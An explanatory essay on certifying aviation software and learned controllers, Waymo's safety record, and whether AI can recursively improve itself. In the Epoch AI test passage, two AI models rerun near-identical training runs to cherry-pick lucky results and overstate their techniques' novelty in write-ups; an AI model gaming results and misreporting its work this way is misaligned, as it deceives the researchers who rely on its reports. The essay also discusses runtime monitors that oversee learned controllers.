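American and European rules for airliners classify the ways an aircraft's systems can fail by their consequences. The worst class, a catastrophic failure condition, would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people aboard. The regulators' guidance requires each such condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophic condition.

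The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than that, or one serious accident per ten million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

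The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to accidents as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition that only just met the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time.

### Why testing alone cannot show it

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it gets through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ need a test so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

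e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 3 million hours a year, so the test would take about 1,000 years. One failure during the test would raise the required total from about 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the classic case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the figure above. They calculated that testers running a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allowed more than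 ten copies.

They then examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failing on a given input had fallen from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the last, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would alone take about 340,000 years.

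The other shortcut is voting. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run per second, that gives about one failure in 100 million hours, and testers could check each program in a few weeks. However, programmers working separately tend to find the same things difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Testing cannot rule out rare shared errors either, because a century of testing would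 probably miss a shared failure that happens once in ten million hours.

In simulation, 10,000 aircraft each flying 100 times faster than real time would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. This is worth doing because it can uncover many faults, but it measures how often the software fails in the simulator. A type of icing or sensor fault that nobody put into the simulator will not appear however long it runs, and such omissions are likely to matter most when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

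Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on demonstrating it by experiment, and they liked neither. Aviation has in effect chosen the second for software.

### What engineers use instead

Engineers can still estimate how often a given computer or sensor will fail, and they install two or three with separate power supplies and wiring. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This protection covers only the parts that engineers duplicate, and in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents the flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor.

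Regulators specify how carefully aircraft software must be developed instead of measuring its failure rate. Software is assigned one of five assurance levels, based on a safety analysis of what would happen if each function went wrong. At the strictest level, developers link every requirement to the code that fulfils it, test the logic of every decision in the code, and have much of the work checked independently. Nobody has measured how this process affects the failure rate, so whether it achieves one failure in a billion hours is a matter of judgement. The best evidence that it does is airliners' long safety record, which came after the decision to trust the method.

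A third approach, called run-time assurance, is to pair a complex controller with a simple monitor. The monitor checks a few quantities, such as height and angle of bank, and hands control to a basic backup if they approach a dangerous value. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup shouldn't fly all the time if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer is that the backup can do little else. It might level the wings and climb, but it could not fly an efficient route or win a dogfight. On the X-62A, the safety pilots served as both monitor and backup.

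A monitor divides an impossible test into two feasible ones. Suppose a learned controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to rescue the aircraft in one of every 100,000 such cases. Together, these rates give one disaster in a billion hours. Testers could check the first rate with about 30,000 hours of flying and the second with about 300,000 simulated emergencies.

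Butler and Finelli's objection to voting applies here too, because a storm that disrupts the controller may also disrupt the monitor. A very simple monitor can avoid part of this problem if engineers have proved its logic correct. The proof may have missed a flaw, but that flaw would be present on every flight, so it is no more likely to exist when the controller struggles. The chance of a disaster is then no greater than the chance that the controller fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor contains any flaw. The monitor still needs trustworthy sensors and a working backup. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and concluded that learned systems still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

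### Proofs about a neural network

Mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range, which testing cannot. Researchers have tried it most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses the advisory from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together the networks take up about 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs and 300 internal nodes in six layers.

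Each node in the network outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, so a solver can break the network into a finite number of simple cases and check them all. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports such proofs for 177 regions of input. In 125 of them, no input in the region could produce a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 the proof ruled out particular wrong advisories.

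These proofs concern a single moment, but a collision develops over time. An advisory turns the aircraft, the turn changes the geometry, and the network then gives another advisory, so a proof about collisions has to follow the whole loop. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that aircraft guided by the 45 ACAS Xu networks could never collide.

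Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the prototype was unsafe, so it could not be proved safe. They rounded the aircraft's positions and angles to a grid, which left a finite number of situations to check. They then worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could have led to each one under the network's advisories. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flew straight. These assumptions all favoured the system, but they still found ways for the aircraft to collide.

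The finding shows that checking thousands of separate moments can miss a failure that unfolds over a minute. It concerns a compressed early prototype, so it does not show that any collision-avoidance system in service is unsafe. It also supports the case for narrow systems. Bak and Tran could look for a counterexample because the network had five inputs and five outputs, and because everyone agrees on what a collision is. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a chatbot, because its input can be any text and nobody has managed to list all the ways it could fail.

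### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Conventional certification depends on tracing each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. Developers cannot do this for a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "do not turn towards the other aircraft". Testers also usually measure coverage by counting the lines of code their tests have run, but this does not work for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance for these systems cannot rely on traditional methods.

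The most important distinction in the FAA's roadmap is between "learned" and "learning" AI. Developers train a learned system on the ground and it doesn't change in service, so they can assess the exact version that will fly. A learning system keeps changing in flight, and the roadmap concludes that "it is not possible to qualify each version". Its developers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, including when the system learns something false or specific to one place. The FAA thinks this might require new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

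In 2024 the agency thought internationally agreed methods for safety-critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years, with less critical uses coming first. It gave learning systems lower priority and expected them to remain in basic research for more than three years.

Early guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise covered only models that developers freeze before approval. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists configuration control among the evidence it expects, which means that a developer must know exactly which version is in use. If each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 retrained its own model, the developer would soon have 1,000 versions to track.

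EASA also classifies systems by how much authority people give them. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposed rules give the industry technical guidance on meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that they set general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet replied to public comments on these rules or published a second proposal, which will apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026)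 released a draft paper that goes beyond the proposed rules by extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems.

The June paper covers only narrow AI and says that AGI "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", as quoted in the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). According to the post, in place of traceability EASA requires developers to show that their training data are correct and representative, and to define the exact conditions in which the system will operate. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the uncertainty within known limits. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, applied this approach to a neural-network collision-avoidance system and produced a more detailed description of its operating conditions than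 earlier attempts had.

The first approvals are likely to be for modest tools. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first candidates in Europe were warnings of a runway overrun and the detection of other aircraft. Both give information to a pilot, who can check it by looking out of the window.

### Does reliability work against self-modification?

These rules suggest another reason to separate useful tools from the singularity. Evidence of reliability applies to a particular version of a system, so some of it stops applying when the software changes. If the software changes constantly, there is too little time to collect enough evidence about any one version. Anyone who needs very high reliability therefore has a strong reason to keep software from modifying itself.

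If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft changed its software every night, each version would fly only about 8,200 hours. Even with no failures, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the system fails less than once in about 2,700 hours, a limit about 365,000 times higher than the standard allows. This calculation overstates how much evidence is lost with each change, because developers who alter one part of a conventional program can show that the rest is unchanged. But retraining a neural network can alter every parameter at once, so less of the old evidence carries over.

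The need to show that software is safe already affects what companies build. In its 2024 guidance, EASA observed that some applicants were moving away from machine learning and back to systems that reason from explicit knowledge because of aviation's high safety standards.

The argument is weaker against changes that people approve between versions. The FAA's roadmap explicitly allows a developer to record data in service, retrain the model on the ground and release an update, as long as each new version goes through safety assurance. An autopilot could improve this way over many rounds without changing during a flight. This still falls short of recursive self-improvement, because engineers must carry out each round.

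How often developers can update the software depends on how long checking takes, and checking could become faster. The FAA gives high priority to research on using large language models to write aviation software, test it and trace its requirements. If checking took an afternoon instead of a year, developers could release updates far more often and still meet every rule. The X-62A team has already worked at something like this pace. According to DARPA, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in less than a year. The team could work this fast because safety pilots could take over at any time, so nobody had to show beforehand that each version was fit to fly alone.

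Using a monitor exposes a bigger gap in the argument. If a fixed, well-understood monitor keeps the aircraft safe whatever the main controller does, most of the evidence concerns the monitor, and the controller can change without invalidating that evidence. At least on paper, an aircraft could then run software that learns in flight and still meet a strict standard, because high reliability requires only that the part the safety case depends on stays fixed.

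The argument also applies only where someone requires evidence of reliability. Aviation regulators do, but nobody requires a system that writes code for an AI company to show fewer than one failure in a billion hours. The need for reliability can explain why autopilots are unlikely to improve themselves, but it does not prevent self-improvement in a laboratory with no such standard.

### What millions of driverless miles show

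Learned systems have been used on a large scale in driverless cars, but not yet in aviation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, relies heavily on learned models to recognise what is on the road and predict how it will move. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, injury crashes are common enough to measure over that distance, and the gap is so large that the comparison could be quite inaccurate and Waymo's cars would still have fewer of them.

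Waymo's record is short by aviation's standard. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is about 13.5 million hours, less than half a per cent of the 3 billion that the worked example requires. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three over the distance Waymo analysed, too few for a precise comparison. The record provides good evidence about ordinary injury crashes but little about anything much rarer.

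A rarer problem appeared in November 2026, when several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

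These events don't invalidate the injury figures, since a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle an unusual scene badly. They illustrate Butler and Finelli's point about shared errors. If one person misreads a road closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo could limit where its cars went while it worked on the problem, and in mid-November they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

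### Do rare situations demand general intelligence?

Road closures are predictable. A harder objection to narrow systems is that people also face emergencies nobody has foreseen, and survive them by reasoning from everything they know. If so, a machine that replaces the pilot needs something like a pilot's general intelligence.

United Airlines Flight 232 is probably the best example for this view. In 1989 the aircraft's tail engine broke apart and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew without normal flight controls. The manufacturer had considered this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew, helped by an instructor who happened to be on board, worked out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, which no autopilot of the time could have done. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people on board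 survived the crash landing.

NASA's later work supports the other side. Its engineers wrote software that steers by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, a similar airliner, without the normal flight controls. Once people had seen the emergency, a narrow program could handle it more smoothly than the crew had. General intelligence was essential the first time, but designers could supply it for later emergencies of the same kind.

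Many emergencies do not need a tailored response, even the first time they occur. Autoland lands the aircraft at a suitable airport without diagnosing what has gone wrong in the cabin. Landing soon is nearly always right, whether the pilot has had a heart attack or the air is too thin to breathe, so one response covers many causes, including some its designers never considered. The approach fails when the standard response is itself dangerous or when the software does not detect a problem. The cars that drove into the construction closure seem to have had the second problem, since they could have stopped safely if their software had recognised the closure.

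The requirement is also a rate, so an automatic system may lose an aircraft that a brilliant crew would have saved and still be safer overall, if it avoids enough of the crashes that people cause. The AVweb article makes this case, arguing that flying takes no exceptional intelligence and that machines are more consistent than pilots. That is convincing for routine flight. But nobody has good figures on how often crews rescue a flight from something their automation could not handle, because a rescue that ends in a normal landing may leave little trace in the accident statistics. Without those figures, it is too early to say that a narrow system could replace airline pilots and still meet the standard.

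For now, operators rely on people for general intelligence. The King Air's pilots were there to judge whether Autoland was doing the right thing. Waymo's cars can send a question to a remote employee when the software cannot make sense of a scene, and in one form of Level 3 in EASA's draft, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. None of these arrangements depends on progress towards AGI. But they cost money each time the software needs help, so operators have a reason to want software that handles more unusual cases itself.

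## What would self-improvement need that these systems lack?

Recursive self-improvement requires AI that does AI research, such as inventing a training method or writing faster code for experiments, and that research has to produce a more capable AI. A driverless car that could handle more road closures by itself would drive better, but it would be no better at designing software. The gains from AI research also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding more, or the process will slow down with each round.

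Aviation regulators prefer models that no longer change in use, but freezing each model does not prevent self-improvement across a series of models. A language model with fixed parameters can still write training code for a better successor, and its developers can freeze that successor too.

### A simple model of growth

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of technical progress that weighs research effort against rising difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. A simplified version is

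growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the capability of AI, R is the amount of research effort, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes with more effort. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace of research, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as capability grows. If β is 1, each doubling of capability halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

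When AI does the research, a more capable AI also provides more research effort. In the simplest case R grows in step with A, and replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate then rises as AI improves only if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, the growth rate falls as AI improves. If they are equal, it stays the same, as with compound interest.

Two runs of the model show the difference. Both have a λ of 0.75 and start with a capability of 1, growing at 50 per cent a year. In the run that fades, β is 1.25, and capability after t years is (1 + t/4)². In the run that takes off, β is 0.25, and capability is 1/(1 − t/4)².

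| Years | Capability, β = 1.25 | Growth rate per year | Capability, β = 0.25 | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 40% | 1.78 | 67% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 33% | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 29% | 16 | 200% |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 25% | 1,600 | 2,000% |
| 10 | 12.25 | 14% | – | – |

After exactly four years, the formula for the second run divides by zero and capability becomes infinite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that this hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Exponential growth never reaches one. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and the paper notes that limits in any finite system usually bend a hyperbolic curve into an S-shape long before the singular point.

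After one year the two runs are still close together, so it is hard to tell from a short record of progress which kind of growth is under way. The fading run also keeps growing, and would reach 100 times its starting capability after 36 years, which is slow by the standards of this debate.

### Why an autopilot never starts the loop

An autopilot's output is control commands, and a speech learner's is text or speech. Neither adds to R, so R depends on how many people work on the product and how good their tools are. If the company keeps the same staff, each improvement comes more slowly than the last. To keep improving at a steady rate, it has to keep increasing its effort:

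steady growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

This is how progress works in most industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly distinguished being intelligent enough to do a task from being able to improve one's own intelligence at it. An autopilot could land perfectly in every storm without being able to improve its own intelligence at landing.

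Speech learners come slightly closer to self-improvement. In HuBERT's training, each model supplies the targets for the next, which helps make the next one better. But HuBERT's developers stopped after two or three rounds. Later models learn more from the same recordings, but they don't change the training method their designers wrote, so the process does not get better at producing improvements.

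A narrow tool can also supply training data for a more general system. In 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper, its speech recogniser, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and had trained GPT-4 on the text. But this was a one-off contribution, because GPT-4 did not produce more human speech for Whisper to transcribe.

Money could link narrow AI to self-improvement even where the software does not. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that capable AI earns revenue, the revenue buys computing power and data, and these make AI more capable. An autopilot's profits would have this effect only if its maker spent them on research into more general AI. Even at the leading AI laboratories, where revenue has grown about threefold a year, outside investors fund most of the spending, so their expectations probably matter more than sales.

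### How a narrow system could close the loop

The autopilot and the speech learner are harmless in this respect because of the particular tasks they do. Having only one task would not by itself make a system harmless. Cunningham and colleagues make this precise by dividing capability into two kinds. Narrow capability, C₁, is skill at improving AI algorithms, and broad capability, C₂, is skill at the other work that people pay for. In this fuller model, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Ȧ is the rate at which A increases.

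They state their condition in elasticities. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another while other inputs stay fixed. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself, without extra people or computing power, when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term measures how the efficiency already achieved affects the discovery of further improvements. It equals 1 − β in the simpler model and is usually below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The product represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms raise narrow skill, and narrow skill speeds up the search for better algorithms. The condition does not include broad capability.

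As an invented example, suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises narrow skill by 1.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in narrow skill speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15, so progress accelerates. If C₁ is instead skill at landing aircraft, the product is zero, because better landings do nothing for the discovery of algorithms. The total is then 0.4, and progress fades.

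A program that does AI research could therefore be hopeless at law, medicine and conversation and still meet the condition.

The effects might not spread beyond AI research, however. For broad capability to accelerate as well, Cunningham and colleagues require

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

The added term measures whether better algorithms do more or less for broad capability as efficiency rises. If it were −0.3 in the invented example, the total would fall to 0.85. Narrow skill would take off while broad skill did not, perhaps because developers lacked data about the wider range of work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect this mainly in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answer. They also warn that the acceleration might spread to broad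 capabilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns new tasks from very little data.

A narrow loop can also stall soon after it starts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to score them. It made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so eliminating it would have saved about 5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived progress a "growth spurt", which ends when the parts of the work that AI cannot improve take up nearly all the remaining time.

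### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In October the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it was automating parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

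AI nevertheless accounted for 91.3 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes by September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Yet only 11.9 per cent of pull requests, the batches of changes that engineers submit for approval, were fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the work repeatedly or rewrote core parts by hand. This definition of autonomy is fairly strict, since a pull request that took three one-line instructions would not qualify.

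Faster coding does not necessarily make research much faster. Suppose that coding takes up 30 per cent of a project's time, and the rest goes on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 73 per cent as long as before. Even instant coding would only reduce that to 70 per cent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

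Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, gave AI more credit in November. He said on Google DeepMind's podcast that agents now controlled some of the company's computing power and ran experiments for the next model, though he thought full recursive self-improvement was still far away (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors.

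This can be consistent with the October finding. In the growth model, progress slows unless research effort keeps rising. AI could be supplying much of the extra effort that keeps progress on its old trend, and so be a major factor without causing any acceleration. The situation may also have changed during the autumn.

Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposes a stricter test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Under this test, a series of systems counts as recursively self-improving only if each one helps to build a successor that is more efficient at finding improvements, meaning that it needs less work for a similar gain or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Suppose an AI uses 100,000 processor-hours to find a way of cutting training costs by a tenth. If its successor finds the next such saving in 80,000 hours, the pair passes. If the successor takes 150,000 hours but the company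 has meanwhile tripled its processors, the pair fails, even though the saving arrives in half the time and so from outside this case might look even more like self-improvement than the first.

*When AI Builds Itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, sets out Anthropic's view. It defines recursive self-improvement as technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which excludes AI that merely helps engineers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark found that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Favaro and Clark also compared the choices that people and AI made during research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The second result is more informative because choosing what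 to do next is a large part of research, while extra lines of code do not necessarily make a program better.

Favaro and Clark did not expect daily life to change as fast as work in the laboratory. They wrote, "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) quotes this passage in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* and finds it surprisingly modest for Anthropic. He notes that their article also encourages people to work out how to slow or pause the technology.

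### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues used available data to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and rises by about 6.5 points each time the effective computing power behind a model grows 2.7-fold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

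The actual gain seems to be smaller. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point.

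But 9 per cent is an average, and the benefit has probably grown over time. If the first eight points had made engineers only 10 per cent more productive, the last eight would have to account for a 3.6-fold gain, or more than 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. It equals the ratio of the growth rate of research effort to that of algorithmic efficiency, divided by 6.5. Changing either growth rate changes the threshold substantially.

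| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the main estimate) | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 31% |

Tenfold growth in efficiency is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of that size for the whole process of building a model. At that rate, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Faster growth in effort is also plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold while efficiency is not, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. The evidence suggests that the loop probably did not sustain itself in the period Cunningham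 and colleagues studied, but nobody has the data to say how far off it was.

### Can AI invent new methods?

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, but having ideas and carrying them out are different skills. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI reported a test of both in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The testers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better technique for post-training, the later stage of building a language model. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that paper or had internet access.

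Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for this cut the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would make their techniques look better, and they overstated in their write-ups how new the techniques were. People would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

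Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training also failed to match it, so implementing a known idea was also an obstacle. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models do far better than models of a year earlier would have. Their test is demanding, because a published technique is one of the more successful things its human authors tried, and it covers only one technique.

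Conitzer tried something much easier. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did this without further instructions, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The new model was far less capable than the AI that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps by itself, but not that it can produce radically new ideas.

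Forecasts of self-improvement vary. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth of effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. The two questions differ, because an AI might build its own successor without speeding up progress.

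### The case that there is no path, and the replies

Walsh argued that a machine could improve itself for ever and still not get very far. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence approaches twice its starting level and never passes it:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The sum is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that each gain is half the last. If the first gain were again ½ and each later gain were only 5 per cent smaller than the last, intelligence would approach 11 times its starting level. Walsh observed that AI researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. That is a good reason to expect a high β, but it is not enough to determine whether β is higher than λ.

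In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected, much as Pat Hayes did, that intelligence has many dimensions. He may be right, but the narrow loop needs only one of them, skill at AI research. Kelly also criticised the belief that thought alone solves problems. Scientists have to run experiments, and thinking faster cannot make a cell divide sooner.

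Experiments do limit AI research, even though they run on computers and nobody has to wait for cells. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI produced ideas faster than a company could afford to test them, the extra ideas would be worth little. Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they make a difference. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

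capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10. After that, only more processors can raise capability above 100. New data centres take years to build, so a limit like this would leave people much more time to react than the second run in the growth model does.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, based his doubts on the models available in August 2025. In *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published that month in *The New Yorker*, he argued that bigger models were no longer bringing big gains and that companies had turned to refining what they had. Genewein and colleagues list what AI has done since, including moving a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security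 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting patches for them. Sunehag recounts how, in September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. These achievements do not show that AI can improve itself, but they are strong evidence against the claim that its abilities had levelled off.

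Another of Newport's complaints has held up better. He thinks people who write about superintelligence spend so long on its consequences that they come to treat its arrival as settled. Good's argument makes this mistake easy because it doesn't address how quickly designing better machines gets harder.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is also a sceptic, but his argument exposes a weakness in those of some other sceptics. In a series of blog posts in 2018, he pointed out that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich. Self-improvement alone therefore does not imply an explosion, and the dispute has to be about the rate of improvement. But exponential growth can also be fast. A capability that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as great after a year, which would surely be too fast for people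 to foresee or steer, even without a mathematical singularity.

Conitzer answers the sceptics by pointing to the field's history. Before deep learning, methods kept working less well than researchers had hoped, and academics learnt to distrust grand forecasts. More recently, some methods have worked much better than anyone expected. He now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI will not manage soon. He still allows that self-improvement might fizzle out and leave us with somewhat better AI of much the same kind.

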